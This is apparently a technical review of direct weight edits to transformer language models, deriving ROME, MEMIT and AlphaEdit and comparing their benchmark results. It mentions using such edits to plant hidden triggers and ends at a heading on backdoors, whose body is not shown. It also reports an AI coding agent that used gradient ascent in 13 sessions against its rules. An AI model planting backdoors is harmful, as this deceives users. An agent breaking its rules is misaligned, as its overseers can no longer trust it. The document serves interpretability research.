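# Writing known mechanisms into pretrained transformers by direct weight edits

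## What a direct weight edit is and why known locations matter

A direct weight edit changes what a trained neural network does by rewriting some of its weights, the numbers that determine its computation, without training them. Ordinary training sets weights by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the model's error on examples. In a direct edit, a person or, more recently, an AI agent works out the new weights from a formula or design and writes them into the model. Researchers have used direct edits on language models to replace single facts and plant hidden triggers, and more recently to add procedures such as exact addition of 30-digit numbers.

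An *analytic weight edit* is a change to a model's weights that comes from a formula or a design instead of gradient training. The *host model* is the pretrained model being edited. The *planted mechanism* is the computation that someone deliberately adds and can describe, and the *write site* is the exact set of weights, neurons, heads or layers that the edit changes or adds. Whoever makes the edit knows the write site and what it is meant to do. Nobody has that knowledge about a behaviour that a model learned in pretraining, and much of interpretability research, which tries to explain models by their internal workings, aims to recover it.

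### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation in terms of the *residual stream*: a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

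$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(x')).$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an *unembedding matrix* to get a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. Each component adds its output to the vector, so each logit is a sum with one term per component, provided the analyst holds the final normalization fixed.

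*Attention heads* carry information between positions. At position $i$, a head compares a query from that position with keys from the same and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them.

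An *MLP layer* works on each position separately. Its *up-projection* maps the vector to a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 small), a nonlinear function $g$ acts on each of them, and its *down-projection* maps the result back to the width of the stream. Written neuron by neuron, this is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u,$$

where $k_u$ is neuron $u$'s slice of the up-projection and $v_u$ its slice of the down-projection. Ferrando and colleagues credit Geva and colleagues (2021) with reading the formula as a memory lookup. The *key* $k_u$ detects a pattern in the input, and the *value* $v_u$ is what the neuron writes when the pattern is there.

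*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea more coarsely, treating the whole down-projection $W$ as one store. Each key is the full vector of neuron activations, and its value is the layer's output for that vector. $W$ holds many pairs at once by satisfying $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values. A new association can go into one spare neuron on the neuron-by-neuron reading, but on the whole-matrix reading it takes a *rank-one edit*, which adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to $W$ so that one key yields one new value. This edit usually changes weights across the whole layer. Neither kind of key is related to the keys inside attention heads.

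Hand calculations most often go wrong at normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry; RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, leaves out the subtraction. Doubling everything in the stream therefore leaves a layer's input unchanged, and the effect of a written vector depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) drove a trained neuron from two layers below. The right direction to write was the neuron's input weights multiplied by the gain, minus the component that LayerNorm removes. Dividing by the gain, or keeping that component, suppressed the neuron instead of exciting it.

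### Circuits and the tools for finding them

If a model is a graph of components and connections, a *circuit* is the subgraph that carries out a given behaviour. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example of the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model in 2021. This circuit continues repeated text. One head records the preceding token at each position. A later head uses that record to find the previous occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) emphasises that a circuit describes how components causally interact, whereas a catalogue of what a model represents describes its activations in isolation.

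*Circuit discovery* is any procedure that tries to find such a subgraph from the model itself, either by hand or with an algorithm that searches for the connections the output depends on. Most of these procedures rely on *activation patching*, in which the experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces an internal activation with one from another run, and records how the output changes.

*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced for facts, is a form of activation patching with three runs. A clean run completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is

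$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o],$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cost the correct answer 18.6 percentage points of probability on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token won back 8.7 of them. At that token the MLP layers accounted for much more than attention did, with peak effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points.

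Meng and colleagues inferred from this that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts. Such an inference is a *localization*, a claim about which components hold a piece of knowledge or carry out a behaviour. It goes beyond the measurement, because causal tracing shows where information about an answer is present in a forward pass, and the role of the weights has to be inferred. The resolution of causal tracing is also limited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that experimenters in practice restore several adjacent layers together, with five as the default in their own experiments.

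### Why explanations are hard to score

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) note in *Tracr* that nobody knows the programs that transformers learn, so it is unclear whether an interpretation of one has succeeded. Oskin's counts suggest how large that uncertainty can be. In a 12-layer model, a tally of contributions that ignores their sign spreads a typical prediction over 23,971 components. If positive and negative contributions are allowed to cancel, 53 components account for ninety percent of it. Oskin supports the smaller figure with deletion tests, in which eight components were enough to produce the same token after every other component at that position was silenced. These tests are good evidence about which components suffice for the output, but weaker evidence about how the intact model produces it.

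When the right answer is unknown, researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its *faithfulness*, a measure of how well it preserves the model's output when they replace the signals outside it. The replacements may be signals from another prompt, averages over prompts, or zeros. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it agreed more often with the intact model's answers on unseen prompts or, for one task, completed more of them correctly. On four tasks in pretrained language models, with replacement signals from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method used to discover the circuits. Replacing the surrounding signals appears to be part of the cause, since restoring some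 of the original ones reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers had selected for the test. However, their criterion for the better circuit is also a measure of behaviour. The reference circuits for these four tasks come from earlier researchers' analyses, and there is no independent record to check them against.

In this field, *ground truth* means such a record of the mechanism, obtained independently of the method under test. Lindner and colleagues provided it through a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. But their models are small and clean. One that computes the share of "x" tokens so far has a residual stream of 14 entries, no normalization, and a separate part of the stream for each variable. The benchmark InterpBench, on which Geng and colleagues also ran their test, provides known mechanisms too, but its models are also smaller than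 the language models people want to understand. Success on these models doesn't show that a method can pick a mechanism out of thousands of learned components doing other things. Planting a known mechanism in a pretrained model lets researchers test that.

### What fine-tuning leaves open

Fine-tuning, meaning further gradient training on examples of a task, can also give a pretrained model a new behaviour, but it specifies only the outputs and leaves the mechanism to the optimizer. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) taught two copies of GPT-2-large to recognise strings in which every kind of bracket balances. One copy received ordinary fine-tuning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on general text. The other was also trained to match, layer by layer, the internal states of a compiled program for the task. The copies scored 100.0 and 99.9 percent on the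 standard test, but on strings that were almost balanced, the ordinary copy scored 75.3 percent and the other 96.6 percent. The two had evidently learned to do different things, and Vergara-Browne and Soto point out that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee which mechanism the model uses.

With an analytic edit, the editor knows the mechanism from the start but has to find out how the model behaves. Sometimes the editor can predict from the design a failure that testing would miss. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI coding agent add attention heads and MLP neurons for long addition to two small language models. All ten resulting models answered every problem correctly in a test of up to 30 digits. But the agent wrote in its notes for each model that the circuit looks back over only a limited number of columns to work out a carry, so a run of five to eight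 columns that each sum to 9 can make it fail. Random test problems rarely contain such a run, so the test did not reveal the flaw.

### Four grades of "analytic"

Direct weight edits differ in how many of their numbers the editor can account for. In the strictest kind, every number comes from a formula. Oskin installed the association "after token A, say token B" in a single neuron this way. The key is the average input that the MLP layer receives when A is the current token, minus the average over candidate tokens. The value is B's direction in the unembedding matrix, again minus the average. Oskin wrote both into the neuron that was least active on ordinary text. B rose from rank 578 to rank 1 where A occurred and stayed near rank 780 elsewhere, while the model's loss on held-out text rose from 3.173 to 3.181. Oskin did no fitting, but had to run the model to measure the key and chose the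 strength of the write from a sweep. Fully explained edits do not always work. Only 32 percent of the neuron edits met a stricter standard, which required B to reach the top ten after A, no promotion of B elsewhere, and a rise in loss of less than ten percent.

A looser kind of direct edit uses a formula to write a vector found by optimization. ROME, the rank-one method of Meng and colleagues, is an example. Its weight change is the exact solution of a least-squares problem, but the value vector it writes comes from gradient descent, which searches for an output of the edited layer that makes the model give the new answer. The person making the edit can say when the layer will write that vector, but much less about why the later layers respond to it as they do.

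Another grade consists of hand designs that take some constants from a numerical search, and Rivadeneira Quintero's modules illustrate its boundary. The agent's rules forbade gradients and numerical optimizers on the weights. An audit traced the weights from 55 sessions back to the code that produced them. In 21 sessions, a small search set some of the design constants, such as the strength of a position signal or the direction of a marker vector. Of those sessions, 13 used a form of gradient ascent, against the letter of the rule. None fitted a weight to the answers of task examples. The algorithm in these modules is still the designer's, and the search tuned the parts that connect it to the host.

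The bracket model that imitated a compiled program falls outside the strict definition because its weights came from gradient training, so nobody can list which weights implement which step. Vergara-Browne and Soto did know the program and could decode its variables from the model's residual stream, and noise in that part of the stream hurt performance far more than noise in random directions. But programs did not always transfer completely. In the same study, a model that had received an addition program scored 95.0 percent on its standard test and 0.9 percent on four-digit sums.

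### Three claims about location

"We know where the mechanism is" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an edit that makes a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". One meaning is that we know the write site, which is where the edit changed the weights. Anyone can find it by comparing the model before and after the edit. For ROME, it is one matrix in one MLP layer.

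The new behaviour also depends on components outside that matrix, which have to be identified by experiment. Holmov and colleagues found that attention in later, unedited layers fixes on an amplified signal from the edited layer. This keeps the model from producing the original fact, which is still present in the model. When they removed a tenth of the edited layer's weights in GPT-2 XL, using the same positions for every edit, the model went back to preferring the old answer in 82 percent of the edits that had not been used to choose those positions. A discovery method that identified the later attention heads would therefore be right about part of how the model arrives at "krypton", even though the edit did not change those heads.

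A successful edit is very weak evidence of which components produced "radium" before the edit. Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked at nearly every layer they tried in GPT-J, and that its success on a given fact had almost no relation to where causal tracing placed that fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness, using optimized edits to attention heads. Edits at 16 randomly chosen heads were often as effective as edits at the 16 heads chosen by a standard localization method.

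The write site comes closest to containing the whole mechanism when an edit adds an ability and replaces nothing. In 54 of Rivadeneira Quintero's 55 sessions, the agent left every original weight unchanged. It also put almost all of the added parts behind a *gate*, which holds their output at exactly zero unless a chosen condition is met. Even so, the new heads rely on the host to split the text into tokens, supply the token vectors and provide the position signals they use to find the right digits. A circuit for the addition that listed only the added heads and neurons would omit parts they need to run.

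## Writing one association with a rank-one edit

A typical request for ROME, the rank-one method of Meng and colleagues, is to make a model complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow" instead of the true answer, "Ankara". ROME uses a key $k$ that represents the subject, Gazi University, and a value $v$ that leads the model to answer "Glasgow" when the edited MLP layer outputs it. A formula then gives a new down-projection $W'$ that satisfies $W'k = v$ and changes the layer's response to other keys as little as possible. Two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, obtain keys and values in much the same way but write them with different formulas.

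### Computing the key and the value

The key comes from running the model. At the last token of the subject's name, the editor reads the activations of the MLP neurons after the nonlinearity. These depend partly on the preceding text, so ROME averages them over $N$ short texts $x_j$, each followed by the subject $s$:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 and used twenty random prefixes of five or ten tokens. Without the prefixes, their overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1, while using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference. The key depends only on the subject and the text before it, so the relation ("has its headquarters in") does not affect it.

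To find the value, an optimizer treats the layer's output at the subject's last token as a free vector $z$ and searches for the $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big).$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt for the fact, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place of the layer's real output. Minimizing the first term makes the new answer likely. The second term penalizes any change in how the model continues the prompt $p'$, "Gazi University is a". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. ROME runs gradient descent on $z$ for at most 20 steps, without changing any weight, and takes the result as $v$. It then uses a formula to compute the weight edit.

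The penalty doesn't always preserve what the model knows about the subject. After an edit to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this *essence drift*. The search only had to find a vector that produced the target answer, and that vector also carried other associations with Microsoft.

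### Deriving the update

Let $D = W' - W$ be the change to the matrix, and let $r = v - Wk$ be the residual, the difference between the wanted output and the present one. Any $D$ with $Dk = r$ installs the association, and infinitely many matrices satisfy that condition. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, state the rule for choosing among them as

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\,\|Dx\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dk = r,$$

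where $x$ ranges over the keys that ordinary text produces at this layer. The expectation equals $\mathrm{tr}(D C D^\top)$, with $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. This matrix is the *uncentred covariance* of the keys: the average of $xx^\top$ without first subtracting the mean. It records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text, including every kind of token and not only names.

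A vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ brings in the constraint:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(D C D^\top) - \Lambda^\top (Dk - r).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $DC = \Lambda k^\top$. If $C$ has an inverse, then $D = \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$, which is a column vector times a row vector. The rank of one is therefore a consequence of the problem, since nothing so far required it. Substituting this $D$ into $Dk = r$ gives $\Lambda = r / (k^\top C^{-1} k)$, and the update is

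$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ confirms that $W'k = v$ exactly.

Meng and colleagues derived the same formula by assuming that pretraining had left $W$ as the least-squares solution of $WK \approx V$ for all the old keys and values, then minimizing the error of $W'$ on those pairs under the new constraint. When the assumption holds, the error on the old pairs is the original error plus the disturbance $\|DK\|^2$, so both problems have the same answer. The disturbance version is easier to defend because it does not need this assumption, which next-token training does not guarantee.

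Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that ROME also solves a minimum-variance problem. They start with an update of the form $ab^\top$ and model the layer's keys as a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, their symbol for the estimate of $C$. They then look for the $a$ and $b$ that satisfy the constraint and minimize the total variance of $ab^\top x$, the extra output that the edit adds on a random key. This variance is $\|a\|^2\, b^\top \Sigma b$. The constraint requires $a\,(b^\top k) = r$, so one can scale the two vectors to make $a = r$ and $b^\top k = 1$. What remains is to minimize $b^\top \Sigma b$, and the solution is

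$$b = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}k}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1}k}.$$

In this form the two vectors have separate jobs. The column $a$ is what the edit writes, and the row $b$ determines how much of it each key receives. For any other key $q$, the layer's output moves by

$$Dq = r\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The edit thus adds the same vector $r$ for every key, scaled by a number that is 1 for the edited key. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this number in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* for an English fact and its translations in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stayed below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu, so an English edit has little effect on the same subject in those two languages.

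### A worked example

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show what $C$ does. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily than the second, with a mean square of 4 against 1. At present $Wk = (1,1)$, so the residual is $r = (2,-1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$, and dividing one by the other gives $b = (0.2, 0.8)$. The new matrix is

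$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

and $W'k = (3, 0)$, as required.

The output for the common key $(1,0)$ shifts by $(0.4, -0.2)$, and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ shifts by $(1.6, -0.8)$. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix would give $b = (0.5, 0.5)$ and shift both outputs by $(1, -0.5)$. The mean squared disturbance over ordinary text, $\|r\|^2\, b^\top C b$, is 4.0 when $b$ is computed with $C$ and 6.25 when $b$ is computed with the identity. Using $C$ therefore lowers the average disturbance but moves the rare key's output further. Because ROME minimizes this average, it gives the least protection to knowledge that depends on rarely used directions.

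### The original tests

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 requests that each replace a true answer with a false one. The false answers start out improbable, so a model seldom prefers one without an edit. Each request comes with prompts for measuring three things:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one on the edited prompt.
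- The *paraphrase* score, also called generalization, applies the same criterion to rewordings such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- *Specificity* uses other subjects that share the true answer. The news channel TRT Haber also has its headquarters in Ankara, and the model should still prefer "Ankara" for it.

On 7,500 requests in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0 percent for efficacy, 96.4 for paraphrases and 75.4 for specificity. The unedited model scored 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100.0 percent efficacy, but its specificity fell to 40.4. Limiting how far each weight could move raised specificity to 70.3 but cut the paraphrase score to 48.7. ROME was the only method compared that did well on both paraphrases and specificity. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's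 text than the limited fine-tuning's as more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

These percentages don't measure margins. The new answer led the true one by an average of 97.9 percentage points of probability on the edited prompt but 62.7 points on paraphrases, so the edit was a good deal weaker there than a score of 96.4 suggests. The new answer can also be more probable than the true one without being what the model would write. The older question-answering benchmark zsRE counts an edit only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, and ROME passed in 99.8 percent of cases. But zsRE tests specificity on randomly chosen unrelated facts, and Meng and colleagues judged that too insensitive to show damage, which is more likely among similar subjects.

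### MEMIT: many keys and several layers

ROME's formula takes one key. For thousands of facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the exact constraint with a compromise between old and new associations. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys and those of $V_1$ the new values, and let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ hold the residuals. MEMIT minimizes the squared error over the old and new pairs together, and the solution is

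$$D = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the old associations. In ROME it would have no effect, because multiplying $C$ by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally. In MEMIT it determines how much of each edit the layer stores. For a single key, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$. With $C_0 = C$ in the worked example, $s$ is 1.25, so the layer writes 56 percent of the residual and returns about $(2.11, 0.44)$ instead of $(3, 0)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 would reduce the share written to 11 percent.

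MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the editor first uses gradient descent to find a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8. The editor then works upward from layer 3, where it applies the formula to write a sixth of the difference between the current stream at layer 8 and that vector. It runs the model again, measures the remaining difference and writes a fifth of it at layer 4, continuing in this way until it writes all that remains at layer 8. If every write had its full intended effect, each layer would contribute a sixth of the original difference. Measuring again after each write lets the editor use later layers to correct part of the shortfall from earlier ones.

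With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2, about the same as guessing randomly between the two answers. ROME had begun to degrade at 32 edits. With only a few edits, however, it generalized better to paraphrases than MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

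### AlphaEdit: projecting the update away from old keys

In MEMIT, protecting old knowledge competes with writing new facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the competition by confining the update to directions that old keys don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction that almost none of these keys contain. If $\hat U$ holds those eigenvectors as columns, then $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ projects onto the unused directions, and for any matrix $\tilde D$,

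$$(W + \tilde D P)K_0 \approx WK_0.$$

The editor then has no need for a separate term to protect the old keys, and minimizes

$$\|(W + \tilde D P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde D P\|^2 + \|\tilde D P K_p\|^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the update small and the last protects the earlier edits. The solution is

$$D = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

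If the editor in the worked example counts the first direction as used and the second as free, the projection keeps only the second entry of the key, and $b$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Without the penalty on size, the edit still produces $(3,0)$. The output for the common key does not change, and the output for the rare key changes by the entire residual.

| Update | Output for the edited key (1, 1) | Shift for the common key (1, 0) | Shift for the rare key (0, 1) |
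|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (3, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| ROME with $C$ ignored | (3, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| MEMIT's formula, one key, $C_0 = C$ | (2.11, 0.44) | (0.22, −0.11) | (0.89, −0.44) |
| AlphaEdit's projection, no size penalty | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |

AlphaEdit works only if each new key has some component outside the directions already in use. In the example, a subject whose key was $(1,0)$ would project to zero, so AlphaEdit could not edit it.

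The protection would be exact only if the discarded eigenvalues were zero. They rarely are, so Fang and colleagues counted every direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as free. The protection also covers only the keys in the sample. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, applied in successive batches, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for efficacy, 94.2 for paraphrases and 67.9 for specificity. MEMIT scored 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6 under the same conditions. The unedited model's specificity was 89.5, so AlphaEdit's edits still reversed the model's preference on about a fifth of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. It is unclear how much of the gain over MEMIT comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) names the strength of the size penalty and the eigenvalue threshold as other possible causes, and comparing complete methods cannot separate their effects from the projection's.

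### Results under stricter tests

Replication has supported AlphaEdit's main scores within the original range of edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the released code for 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B and obtained main scores of 99.3, 93.4 and 69.0. They could not reproduce the consistency score, which compares the edited model's text with reference texts. They obtained 3.4, while Fang and colleagues had reported 32.4, and they did not determine why. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance held up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general language tasks and made the models less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

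Liu and colleagues applied edits one at a time, over streams of up to 20,877 CounterFact requests. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit ended at 66.3 for efficacy, 58.8 for paraphrases and 50.0 for specificity, while MEMIT ended at 51.0, 51.0 and 49.0. MEMIT's efficacy and specificity add up to 100 here, and almost exactly 100 in the other two host models. A model produces this pattern if it prefers the same answer of each pair whatever the subject, because it then passes one test exactly where it fails the other. An efficacy of 51 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half the edits survived. On zsRE, where the new answer has to be the top prediction, MEMIT's efficacy in Llama 3 8B was 1.0 percent. AlphaEdit's was 22.3 percent in Llama 3 8B but 97.3 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, so how well its edits last depends heavily on the host model. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to growth in the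 edited weights. Rescaling each value vector to a fixed length kept efficacy in Llama 3 8B at 98.0 percent on CounterFact.

Different researchers can get very different results even from a single batch of edits. Verma and colleagues edited English CounterFact facts in Llama-3.1-8B and measured efficacies of 97.0 percent for AlphaEdit, 50.8 percent for ROME and 5.2 percent for MEMIT. When they asked about the edited facts in Chinese, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell to 57.9 percent. They note that MEMIT was weak in their batch setting even in English. Such a low score probably reflects the settings more than the least-squares solution, because whoever applies the formula must choose which layers to edit and how heavily to weight old knowledge.

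CounterFact also makes the task easier by asking for short answers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that 20,534 of its 20,877 new answers are a single token long for Llama 3, compared with 8,686 of 53,287 in KAMEL, a set of facts with longer answers. They scored edits by the text that models generated, and compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Single-token edits succeeded in both, but as answers grew longer, edits deteriorated much faster in the diffusion models. The optimizer had found value vectors that worked when the whole answer was blank, but answers are also partly filled in during generation. An exact write can therefore still fail if its value works only in the situation in which the optimizer found it. Including partly filled answers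 in the search restored much of the performance.

### When two facts need the same key

Since ROME's key $k$ depends only on the subject, all facts about one subject share a key. Suppose an editor wants to change both the location and the founder that a model gives for Gazi University. The layer multiplies the same $k$ by the same matrix for both facts, so it returns the same vector, which has to encode both answers.

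If the edits are made one after the other, the second replaces the first value with its own. The search for the second value starts from the layer's current output, so part of the first edit may survive, but no term in ROME's objective rewards keeping it. In a MEMIT batch, the two facts contribute identical columns to $K_1$ with different targets, so the best least-squares fit to both is the average of the targets. For targets of $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the average is $(1.5, 1.5)$, which may produce neither answer. AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits makes a later edit to the same subject harder, because the update must change the output for $k$ to write the new fact but leave it unchanged to protect the old one. If both terms have equal weight and there is no penalty on the update's size, the update writes half of the residual.

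The usual check for conflicts does not catch this. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues exclude requests that give the same subject and relation two different objects, but they allow different relations for one subject. CounterFact has 21,919 records and 20,391 subjects, so at least 1,528 records reuse a subject. Such collisions are a small part of the benchmark, so its average scores are a poor measure of them. They would be common for anyone updating many facts about the same person or company.

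Near collisions do similar damage on a smaller scale. If two subjects have similar keys after $C^{-1}$ reweights the directions, an edit to one also affects the other in proportion to that similarity. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects for this reason, expecting them to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space. The opposite problem arises when one fact has two keys. The Space Needle is the subject of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" but not of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both statements takes two edits.

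### When C is wrong

The formula protects a direction only to the extent that it appears in the sample used to estimate $C$. A badly wrong estimate can be worse than using no covariance at all. In the worked example, suppose ordinary text has covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ but the editor uses $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The edit then puts most of its change in the direction where ordinary text varies most. The mean squared disturbance is 13, compared with 4 for the correct matrix and 6.25 for no covariance.

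The sample must also be large enough, because $C$ has no inverse when there are fewer samples than entries in the key. With somewhat more samples, the inverse exists, but its largest entries come from the smallest and least certain eigenvalues of $C$. Sampling more text of the same kind reduces this noise but does not add directions that such text never uses. Verma and colleagues found that the keys of English and of distant languages such as Hindi occupy very different subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B, at angles of more than 75 degrees. An update confined to directions that English text does not use could therefore interfere with knowledge that the model uses in Hindi, and a specificity test in English would not detect the interference.

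An edit can still do harm when the estimate of $C$ is good. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, used the same formula to correct single errors in an English-to-German translation model. Before editing, the model scored 32.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Separate edits lowered the score to 31.2, 28.4, 19.0 and 17.4. Randomly dropping part of each update recovered much of the loss. The experiments used 100,000 keys, and results were similar with a million, so a shortage of samples was probably not the main cause. The formula minimizes the disturbance to one layer's output subject to the constraint, but that minimum can still be large, and the formula does not account for how sensitive later layers are to it.

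### When a single edit collapses the model

Some ROME edits ruined the host model immediately. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Among the edits that caused collapse, the highest perplexity was 26,085 in GPT-2 XL and 10,575 in Llama 2 7B, compared with highs of 74 and 37 among normal edits.

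The fault was mainly in the released code, which did not implement the published formula. The code used the averaged key $\bar k$ in some places and the key $k_u$ from the prompt without prefixes in others. In the published formula, the denominator is $k^\top C^{-1} k$, which is always positive when $C$ is invertible. With two different keys, it becomes $\bar k^\top C^{-1} k_u$, which can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update very large.

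The worked example shows how easily this happens. Let $\bar k = (1,1)$ as before and $k_u = (1, -0.2)$. The denominator drops from 1.25 to 0.05, and $b$ grows from $(0.2, 0.8)$ to $(5, 20)$. With the residual computed from $k_u$, the output for the rare key moves by $(40, 4)$. Using either key consistently would have given a moderate edit. The mixed update still returns exactly $v$ for $k_u$, so a check on the edited prompt alone could miss the fault.

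Using $\bar k$ throughout lowered the highest perplexity among the former collapse cases to 71 in GPT-2 XL and 33 in Llama 2 7B, in line with normal edits. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently reached the same diagnosis and tested both consistent versions in GPT-J. Edits with averaged keys generalized better but had slightly lower efficacy than edits with keys computed without prefixes. In that study, every run of successive edits with the original code ended in collapse. The early comparisons between MEMIT and repeated ROME edits may therefore reflect this error as well as the limits of writing one key at a time.

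## Backdoors written by weight editing

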